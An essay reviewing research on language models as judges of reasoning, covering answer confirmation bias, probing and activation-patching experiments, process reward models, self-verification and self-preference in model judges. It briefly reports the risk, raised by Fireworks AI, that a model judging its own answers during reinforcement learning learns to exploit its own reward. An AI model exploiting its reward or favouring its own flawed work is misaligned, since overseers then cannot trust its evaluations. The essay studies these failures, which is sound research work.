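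DeepSeek (2026) released its general model V4 on April 24. According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained judges the answers itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. Fireworks AI, which sells training services, warns that such a model can develop blind spots or learn to exploit its own reward. Dash and colleagues found the same dangers in a much smaller model.

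These examples come from only two companies, so they don't show how common such training is. The claim that standard post-training doesn't teach judging fits the recipes that developers published up to about 2025, but these examples show that it doesn't hold for every large model released in 2026.

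## Whether reasoning models judge the reasoning or only the answer

A model rewarded for correct verdicts may learn to check only the final answer. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer and flawed reasoning to a wrong one. Sun and colleagues, whose truck and television problems appeared earlier, therefore built a dataset of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

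### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The dataset contains 1,001 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer collection of solutions with marked errors. The researchers introduced one of four flaws into each and checked the results by hand.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | A model replaced the derivation with claims that the answer must be right | 256 |
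| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question that the solution relies on | 258 |
| Missing step | They deleted an essential step from the solution | 228 |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | 259 |

Two control sets of 861 solutions each show whether a grader is generally lenient or strict. In one set, both the reasoning and the answer are right, and in the other, both are wrong. Graders saw six graded examples, and any grade below the full 3 points counted as detecting a flaw.

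They tested nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers also report that six of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and GPT 5, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each of the nine gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at most 2.6% of the solutions with wrong answers. The results varied much more for flawed solutions with right answers, as these five models show.

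| Model | Flawed solutions marked down (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7 |
| GPT 5 | 51.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2 |

A judge that solved each problem and compared only the answers would still catch many of the missing premises, which make up 26% of the dataset, because it would find those problems unsolvable. It would mark down the other solutions only when its own answer was wrong, which happens at most about 5% of the time for the six models with solving results. A judge that solved problems as well as these models do could therefore catch about 30% of the flaws without checking the reasoning, so o1's 25.2% is no evidence that it paid attention to the reasoning. The other four models must have judged the reasoning at least some of the time.

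The models caught most circular solutions but had particular trouble with shuffled and missing steps. They also did worse on MATH than on the easier GSM8K problems.

### The comparison with people

The researchers also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each solved three GSM8K problems and graded nine solutions following the same instructions as the models. They solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers.

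Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore caught more of the flaws than people did. But the models' grading fell further below their own solving than people's did. The difference was 6.3 points for people, at least 15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 43 for GPT 5.

That measure favours weaker solvers, whose scores have less room to drop. It also favours graders who are strict with every solution, and people marked down 17% of the sound ones. A fairer comparison takes the share of sound solutions that a grader accepts and subtracts the share of flawed ones. People score 58 points, Fable 5 at least 74 and GPT 5 at most 48. People still tell sound solutions from flawed ones better than GPT 5 does, but less well than Fable 5. Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people graded only the easier problems.

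People spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, but the models wrote more tokens grading the flawed solutions than solving problems.

### How the models reach their verdicts

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to what they call answer confirmation bias. A model works out the right answer, finds it in the solution, and is then inclined to accept whatever reasoning comes with it. They looked for this bias in the models' written reasoning and internal activity, and in the effect of changing the answer.

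In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without subtracting the last 15. DeepSeek R1 flagged the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally".

To study many such cases, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the reasoning that graders wrote. It recorded whether each grader solved the problem independently or traced the student's steps, and whether the grader missed the flaw, explained it away as R1 did, or penalised it. Graders often solved the problem themselves and then missed or excused the flaw, but they stopped excusing flaws when the answer was wrong.

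These classifications are weak evidence for the bias. The instructions to Haiku defined independent solving as getting the right answer, matching it with the student's and then glossing over the student's steps. Because that definition already includes the failure, the label cannot show that solving first causes it. Haiku also agreed with a human annotator on only 73 of 100 examples, when chance agreement would be about 51. Of the 47 graders Haiku classified as solving independently, the human thought 18 had traced the steps. For models whose full reasoning is private, Haiku saw only the developer's summary.

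### What the activations contain

A model can fail to report a flaw even when its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, contain information about it. Sun and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers that used a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the reasoning was valid.

Researchers trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted from flawed ones it had rejected. The probe classified about 89% of new examples from these two groups correctly, but less than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

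A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, since the verdict matched the truth in both training groups. Such a probe would fail whenever the verdict was wrong.

The mix of flaws also differs between the groups. If GPT-oss-20B's detection rates for each flaw hold across the dataset, circular solutions make up about 42% of the flawed solutions it rejected but only 4% of those it accepted. A probe could do well in training partly by recognising the pompous style of circular solutions, which would not help it detect shuffled steps.

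The researchers also trained a probe on all three groups, including the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The probe still performed close to chance on those solutions, which the researchers describe as linearly inseparable from valid reasoning. But their results for each type of flaw suggest otherwise. The table compares how often, in percent, each model's verdict and the probe detected each flaw.

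| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict | GPT-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

GPT-oss-20B's verdicts caught fewer than a quarter of the shuffled solutions, while the probe caught 84%. The probe must therefore have caught at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted, even if it caught every one that the model rejected. The probe's average across all flaws can hide this result by falling close to chance if the probe does badly on the others. For shuffled steps, the information is present but the verdict doesn't reflect it, which fits the view that judgment needs to be elicited. For missing premises, the probe was hardly better than the verdict,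 which the researchers take as a genuine failure to detect the flaw.

Other probes tracked the model's activations as it wrote its evaluation. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B went on to accept, the probes' estimate of the probability that the reasoning was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. This is consistent with confirmation bias, but the estimate would also rise if the probes were predicting the verdict instead of detecting whether the model judged the reasoning valid.

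### Changing the answer inside the model

To test whether the right answer causes the lenient verdict, the researchers intervened on the model's activations. They took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to the correct final answer, changing 9 to 10, for example. They ran the model on the altered text and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original text and replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones, so that the model read the same text as before but with the activations for a wrong answer.

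Replacing the activations in every layer changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 80.5% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% for Qwen3-4B and 55.6% for GPT-oss-20B. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, the rate was between 40% and 46%, depending on the flaw. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed the verdict less often, from 14% of cases for GPT-oss-20B to 47% for Qwen3-0.6B.

So the answer influences the verdict. But a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, whatever the reasoning. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had approved a wordy solution that never derived its algebraic expression. After the replacement, it rejected the solution because it thought the first coefficient should be 21, not 22, and did not object to the missing derivation. In another example, it still approved an empty argument after the replacement because it considered the answer correct.

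The rates were also similar for all four flaws. The researchers take this as a sign that the answer matters regardless of the flaw, but we would also expect similar rates if the models were only noticing a wrong answer. A useful control would make the same replacement in sound solutions. If verdicts on those changed just as often, the experiment would show that models reject wrong answers, not that right answers make them overlook bad reasoning.

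After the replacement, graders traced the steps more often and missed the flaw less often, according to the same kind of automatic classification. This supports the researchers' account, though the reservations about the classifications still apply.

### Whether training on outcomes is to blame

Sun and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes, as in RLVR, causes the bias, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. They studied only models that had already been trained and did not compare different training methods.

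Developers train process reward models to score each step of a solution, so these models offer a partial test of whether lack of practice at judging steps explains poor judgments of reasoning. Despite this training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 93.8% of those with wrong answers. It accepted only 79.3% of the sound solutions, so it separated sound from flawed reasoning about as well as GPT 5 did. It caught 91% of circular solutions but 49% of those with a missing step.

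Training on steps doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the answer, however, because the step labels may come from answers. Human labels are expensive, so developers often use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues the solution from a given step several times and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a mistake or fill a gap as it continues, so a bad step can be labeled correct. Sun and colleagues suggest that process reward models acquire the bias in this way.

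In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained two process reward models from the same starting model, one on labels derived from answers and the other on human labels. On solutions with right answers but faulty steps, the model trained on answer-derived labels located the error 3.8% of the time. The model trained on human labels located it 38.2% of the time, despite having fewer training examples. The datasets also differ in their problems and solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

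Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that Sun and colleagues later tested, came from the same project and located 53.9% of the errors. Its training data included only examples on which Monte Carlo estimation and a judging model agreed about the error. Because Monte Carlo estimation relies on final answers, the labels still depended partly on them. The model's failures are therefore evidence against the explanation that models simply lack practice at judging steps, but not against the explanation that training on outcomes is the underlying cause.

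Even the human labels left most of the errors undetected. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points to another cause: wrong solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first mistake. "Correct" labels can therefore outnumber "incorrect" ones, and a model trained on them learns to label steps correct too readily.

Rewards based on outcomes can also improve how a model judges steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model mark every step of a solution and then judge the outcome, but rewarded only the verdict on the outcome. On ProcessBench, the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking for finding the first error rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Unlike ordinary RLVR, this method rewards a model for judging solutions rather than producing them. According to the researchers' analysis, it should work less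 well when the validity of the steps does not determine the outcome. Sun and colleagues' dataset is an extreme case, because every outcome is right and every argument is flawed, so the reward would favour a judge that ignored the flaws.

### Flaws that models make themselves

The flaws that Sun and colleagues studied may be unrepresentative, because solutions rarely have their steps in random order. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected flaws that arose naturally when models answered university-level questions in science, mathematics and engineering. Experts found that about 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a faulty derivation.

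The researchers built a test of 2,530 solutions from such responses, choosing ones on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts. Judges had to assess both the final answer and the whole solution. A solution counts as valid only if its answer is right and the derivation supports it. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with and without reasoning before the verdict.

| Judge | Answer, without reasoning | Whole solution, without reasoning | Answer, with reasoning | Whole solution, with reasoning |
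|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 77.1 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.6 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3 | 85.6 | 91.6 | 88.0 |

Every judge was better at assessing the answer than the whole solution, as Sun and colleagues would expect. But reasoning before the verdict narrowed the gap for all four judges. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 10.7 points to 4.4. If reasoning mainly led models to derive the answer and then overlook flaws in the argument, it should have widened the gap. These figures combine sound and unsound solutions, so they don't show how many faulty derivations each judge caught.

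The bias's practical effect depends on how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, and estimates vary widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that mismatches between reasoning and answer were extremely rare on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer, and found that a substantial share had errors in the reasoning, especially on harder problems.

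*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports flaws in about 26% of a base model's correct responses before reinforcement learning, and in 8% of correct test responses after training that rewarded only outcomes. Such training may therefore improve the reasoning a model produces, even if it does little to improve how the model judges other reasoning. But language models checked for these flaws, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking responses after training and Gemini 2.5 Pro checking the MATH-500 solutions. If such judges miss flaws when the answer is right, the low figures may be underestimates.

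### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so they may not have considered the omission a flaw. In the bicycle problem, many teachers would accept a solution that gives 25 miles without writing out 40 minus 15. The grading instructions warned against logical leaps, but none of the six examples showed a missing step. One of the examples showed shuffled steps, so a model that accepts shuffled steps is failing to apply an explicit standard.

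Under a formal standard, omitting a rule from a proof can be a clear error. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that a system is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, which leaves out the rule connecting these facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule. Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose of the proof. A reader who knows the rule can follow the argument, but the step as written does not establish the conclusion.

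Models can also recognise a flaw but disagree with the expert about how much it matters. In two of the cases *RealMath-Eval* examines, the judge named the student's main error and still gave too high a score. *RealMath-Eval* attributes this more to the judge's scoring standards than to its ability to detect errors.

More specific grading instructions can help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) divided grading among five judges, one for the final answer and four for particular kinds of error in the steps. Together, the judges agreed closely with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found.

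But unclear standards can't explain everything. Sun and colleagues also tested four open models with a shorter prompt instructing them to mark a solution incorrect if it contained logical gaps, leaps or invalid steps, even if the answer was right. The models were still much less accurate at judging the flawed solutions than the sound ones.

A judge can also accept a step because it sounds plausible. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers altered steps in chains of reasoning and asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether each step followed. When o4-mini missed an alteration, it tended to call the step a valid next step without checking it. It missed alterations more often in steps with procedural words such as "substitute" or "cancel" and caught them more often in steps with concrete mathematical expressions. This failure does not depend on the final answer being right, so answer confirmation is probably not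 the only cause of lenient judging.

Finding the error seems to be much easier when the answer is wrong, since a judge that knows this also knows there is a mistake to find. *Cliff* (2026) had models and human experts mark the first mistake in incorrect solutions. Strong solvers agreed closely with the experts, and even models that solved far fewer of the problems located the mistakes reliably.

### When solving first helps a judge

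If models judge badly because they solve the problem and look for their own answer, perhaps they should judge without solving it first. But *Do Before You Judge* found that solving first can help, at least in a task where only the final answer mattered. The study tested 11 models as judges of answers by three weaker models, on subjects that included mathematics and general knowledge.

For each question, they recorded whether the judge could answer it (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the answer under review was right (A). Most judges were biased towards approval, so their verdicts were more often right when A was right. To remove this influence, the researchers used a partial correlation:

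r(G, J given A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²))

Each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three variables. On three representative datasets, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. A model's ability to answer a question therefore only weakly predicted whether it would correctly judge someone else's answer to that question.

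The researchers then showed each judge its own earlier answer, labelled as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The original prompt had already told judges to solve the question first, so solving it does not by itself explain the improvement. One possible explanation is that seeing another answer while solving the question biases the judge towards that answer, whereas an answer the judge wrote beforehand is independent of it.

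Some of the increase is built into the method. A judge that approves exactly those answers that match its own will be right about every right answer it could have given itself, and wrong about every right answer it couldn't. Suppose that such a judge solves a share a of the questions, and that when it is wrong, its answer matches the wrong answer under review with probability c. If the judge's success is unrelated to the other model's, then

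true positive rate = a

false positive rate = (1 − a) × c

With a = 90% and c = 20%, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. With a = 40% and the same c, it accepts 40% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. If 60% of the answers under review are right, the stronger judge is correct 93% of the time and the weaker one 59%, slightly below the 60% it would get by approving everything.

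On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the other model had not, F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the original prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with the reference. On questions that the judge had answered wrongly, the reference made its verdicts worse. Overall, the reference helped on MMLU-Pro once the judge could answer more than about half the questions itself.

If a solution had the right answer but flawed reasoning, the same judge would accept it with probability a. A better solver would approve more of these flawed solutions, with the stronger judge in the example approving 90% and the weaker one 40%. Comparing answers therefore works well for a capable judge when only the answer matters, but misleads that judge when the reasoning matters. The judge then has to compare the student's steps with its own derivation, without crediting the student with steps the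 student didn't write.

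## Whether the weakness is in judging or in judging one's own work

A model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its answer, so a model that judges its own answers poorly may still judge other answers well. Lu and colleagues compared the two abilities by having models judge their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated models.

### Judging relatives and strangers

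The researchers tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They grouped models of different sizes from one series, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, into a family, and treated base models as a separate family from their post-trained versions. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, common sense and specialist knowledge. The researchers generated the puzzles for three of them: Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, products of 4-by-4 matrices, and 3SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy several logical conditions at once. They prompted each judge to mark a student's answer and did not reveal which model had written it.

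Verifier gain is the improvement from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts. Among the 21 post-trained models, it was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. In a separate test on 144 solver-verifier pairs, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy rose when the solver had up to ten attempts. Models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves and other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

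Part of the difference in gain arises because the same judge adds less when the solver is already right nearly all the time, as the example of the strict verifier showed. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the answers from other families include many by much weaker models, so the gains would differ even if the judge's error rates were the same for every author. False positive rates don't depend on the share of right answers, so they are better evidence of a weakness specific to familiar work.

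The researchers measured resemblance by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent each solution's meaning, then comparing these for each pair of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. But solutions that reach the same answer tend to resemble each other, so high similarity may mean that two models make the same mistakes, rather than that a verifier favours familiar reasoning.

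Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and AIME. It helped less on factual questions, consistent with the results of *Mind the Gap*, and on matrix products, which according to Lu and colleagues offer no shortcut for checking. Self-evaluation helped little on any of the tasks, even those that are easier to check.

### Before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of two Qwen families. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers, but they were more likely to accept their own wrong ones and gained less from self-evaluation. Both families became better at judging other families' answers, with Qwen3 improving more.

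This result suggests that post-training affects a model's judgment of its own answers differently from its judgment of other models' answers. If it had damaged judgment in general, the models should also have become worse at judging other families, and if it had improved their judgment of every answer equally, self-evaluation should have improved too. Testing a model only on its own answers can therefore miss a real improvement in judging, and testing it only on other models' answers can overstate how well it evaluates its own.

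The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from following instructions better, since base models often struggle with the question-and-answer format. Judging one's own work and judging someone else's also share some skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models that practised judging only their own attempts became better at judging another model's solutions.

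### Familiar reasoning or leftover errors

Lu and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why strong models gain so little from judging themselves. First, the models may favour reasoning that resembles their own, and post-training may strengthen this bias. Second, reasoning models often check their work before they finish an answer, so they may already have corrected the mistakes they can recognise. The mistakes left for a second check would then be mostly ones they can't recognise.

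The researchers searched solutions for phrases that suggest such checking, including "let me verify", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases are a rough indicator, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. But the two families that used them most also gained least from a separate round of self-evaluation.

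Selection could produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in its first drafts and can recognise 25. If it judged these drafts, it would accept the other 15, a false positive rate of 38%. Now suppose it corrects 20 of the recognisable mistakes as it works. Only 20 mistakes remain and it still accepts 15 of them, so its false positive rate doubles to 75%, although its judgment is no worse. The model hasn't corrected other families' mistakes in this way, so its false positive rate for them would not rise.

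An experiment could separate the two explanations by stopping a model when it first reaches an answer, before it checks anything, and having it judge that draft in a new conversation. The model should accept a much smaller share of its wrong drafts than of its wrong final answers if selection is the cause, but similar shares if familiarity is, because it wrote both. Researchers could then have another model reword the wrong final answers without correcting them. A drop in acceptance would suggest a bias towards the model's own wording. To test for a bias towards its reasoning, they would need solutions that reach the same wrong answers through different reasoning.

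In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged all six models' wrong answers, without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easily other judges accepted each model's errors. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the wrong answer was the judge's own. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

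The researchers then hid the wrong answers and had the models solve the questions again. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. The models therefore seem to accept their own errors largely because they would make them again, not just because being shown the answer sways their judgment. This supports the idea that the remaining errors are ones a model can't detect, but the experiment did not test whether earlier self-checking had removed the others.

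A model can more easily judge errors on questions it answered correctly. Other models' errors include some on such questions, but its own do not. The analysis allows for differences in how each judge treats each question, but it may not completely remove the advantage a model has when judging other models' errors.

Some errors may also be harder than others for a model to detect in its own work. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found self-evaluation less reliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, than on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation rather than a demonstrated mechanism, that a model may detect that its reasoning is fragile but miss that a fluent answer is false.

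### Labels and conversational roles

Telling a model who wrote an answer can change its judgment even when the answer stays the same. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, a model's reply already contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the same claim came from the user, the model explained that the answer is 2. Tsui defines the blind spot as

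blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Self-Correction Bench measures how much less often models correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user's message. This shortfall averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the shortfall by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the mistake but did not do so unprompted. But the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. A user's message calls for a response, which gives a model more occasion to reconsider than continuing its own reply does.

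Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contains few self-corrections. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply. The blind spot can't explain Lu and colleagues' results, because they presented every answer to the judges as a student's.

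The errors in the main test were not the models' own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author was not enough to get most of these errors corrected, as the selection explanation would predict.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how labeling work as a judge's own or another's affects its scores, using a task that removed the influence of writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. Each model then rated all the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average than the others. This preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the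 strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set similar scores.

The researchers then matched sets that a judge had rated about equally and labelled them as the judge's own or another model's. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had chosen them. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. A belief about authorship can therefore bias a judge that shows no preference for its own work when the author is hidden.

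### Self-preference and difficult questions

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for this by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries more than human ratings justified, especially GPT-4. GPT-4 could also distinguish its summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own summaries, self-preference changed roughly in proportion. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but noted that the correlation could not prove it.

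Summaries have no single right answer, so it is hard to tell when a judge overrates its own summary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models. When only one answer in a pair was right, they called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

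On MATH-500, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences for its own answers in such pairs were legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model usually has the right answer. A model that always chose its own answer would judge correctly whenever it had solved the problem, so it would seem to judge better as it got better at solving. This weakens the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that better solvers are better judges, which rests on correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two abilities.

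Harmful self-preference is also hard to interpret. It appears only on questions that the judge got wrong, and a judge may choose wrong answers to those questions whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the better answer the same. They measured

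excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. The table gives results for five judges on MMLU. The first column of figures is the average probability, in percent, that a judge picks its own wrong answer, and the second is the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess self-preference |
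|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong answer 62% of the time, but it also picked other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Most of its apparent self-preference was therefore a failure to recognise the right answer. The largest models still picked their own wrong answers clearly more often than other models' wrong answers on this benchmark. The overall findings held among pairs in which both models gave the same wrong answer, so a model's belief in its answer can't fully explain the difference. Familiar wording or reasoning might account for some of it.

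On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the excess disappeared. When GPT-4 compared another model's summary with a worse one, it was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick the worse one if it had written that summary itself than if a third model had. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, so these results depend on its judgment.

Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce the self-preference that remained after their control, and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Reasoning may therefore help a judge with difficult questions without removing its preference for its own work.

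### Faults that a model cannot fix

If the difficulty of a problem matters more than who wrote the answer, a model should also misjudge other models' answers to problems it can't solve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this with deliberately damaged answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. One change removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each tried to repair the answers, once with feedback explaining the fault and once without.

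Gemini 3 Flash then compared pairs of Qwen's revisions, one written with feedback and one without, in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault. It preferred the correct revision 87.7% of the time when Gemini itself had fixed the same fault without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Self-preference can't explain the difference, because Qwen wrote both revisions. However, the faults Gemini needed help with may have been harder for any judge to spot, so the result doesn't show that being unable to fix a fault causes a model to misjudge it.

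Using a stronger judge helped with Qwen's revisions but made almost no difference with Gemini 3 Flash's. On pairs of Qwen's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the correct one 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen itself. On pairs of Flash's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the correct one 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for Flash itself. All these figures count ties as mistakes. The researchers attribute the difference to ability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is far stronger than Qwen3-8B but closer to Flash. But the two Gemini models may also tend to miss the same errors, and testing an equally strong judge from another family would help separate these explanations.

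## What follows for using a model as its own critic

A model that tends to accept errors it would make again can still filter its own answers, but filtering may only slightly raise the share that are right. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and its self-check accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the check accepts on average 66.5 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right. If a verifier from another model family accepted as many right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, about 85% of the accepted answers would be right.

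If the self-check makes the same errors each time, repeating it adds nothing, because it accepts the same 24 wrong answers. If the errors were independent, the effect of repeating it would depend on how the system combined the verdicts.

| Check | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, once | 66.5 | 24.0 | 73% |
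| Self-check, three times, same errors | 66.5 | 24.0 | 73% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 69.5 | 26.9 | 72% |
| All three must approve, independent errors | 60.0 | 15.4 | 80% |
| Verifier from another family, once | 66.5 | 12.0 | 85% |

Taking a majority vote over several checks makes this filter slightly worse, even if the checks' errors are independent, because a wrong answer that each check has an 80% chance of approving usually gets a majority.

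Real self-checks fall between the two extremes. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) cites a formula for how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation between them:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between checks is 0.5, ten checks are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of checks is equivalent to more than two. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, found that a majority of three self-checks was about as accurate as a single check. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting hardly helped on olympiad proofs, but that a stricter rule, rejecting a proof if any check reported an error, did help. That rule still cannot catch errors that the model misses on every check.

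### Revising without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its answer without new information such as a test result. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that this usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds.

Earlier studies had reported gains from revision, but some of them stopped revising once the model's answer matched the known one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With revision stopped this way, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Another gain came from a feedback prompt that contained instructions missing from the original prompt. When Huang, Chen and colleagues moved those instructions to the original prompt, the initial answers improved and revision made them worse.

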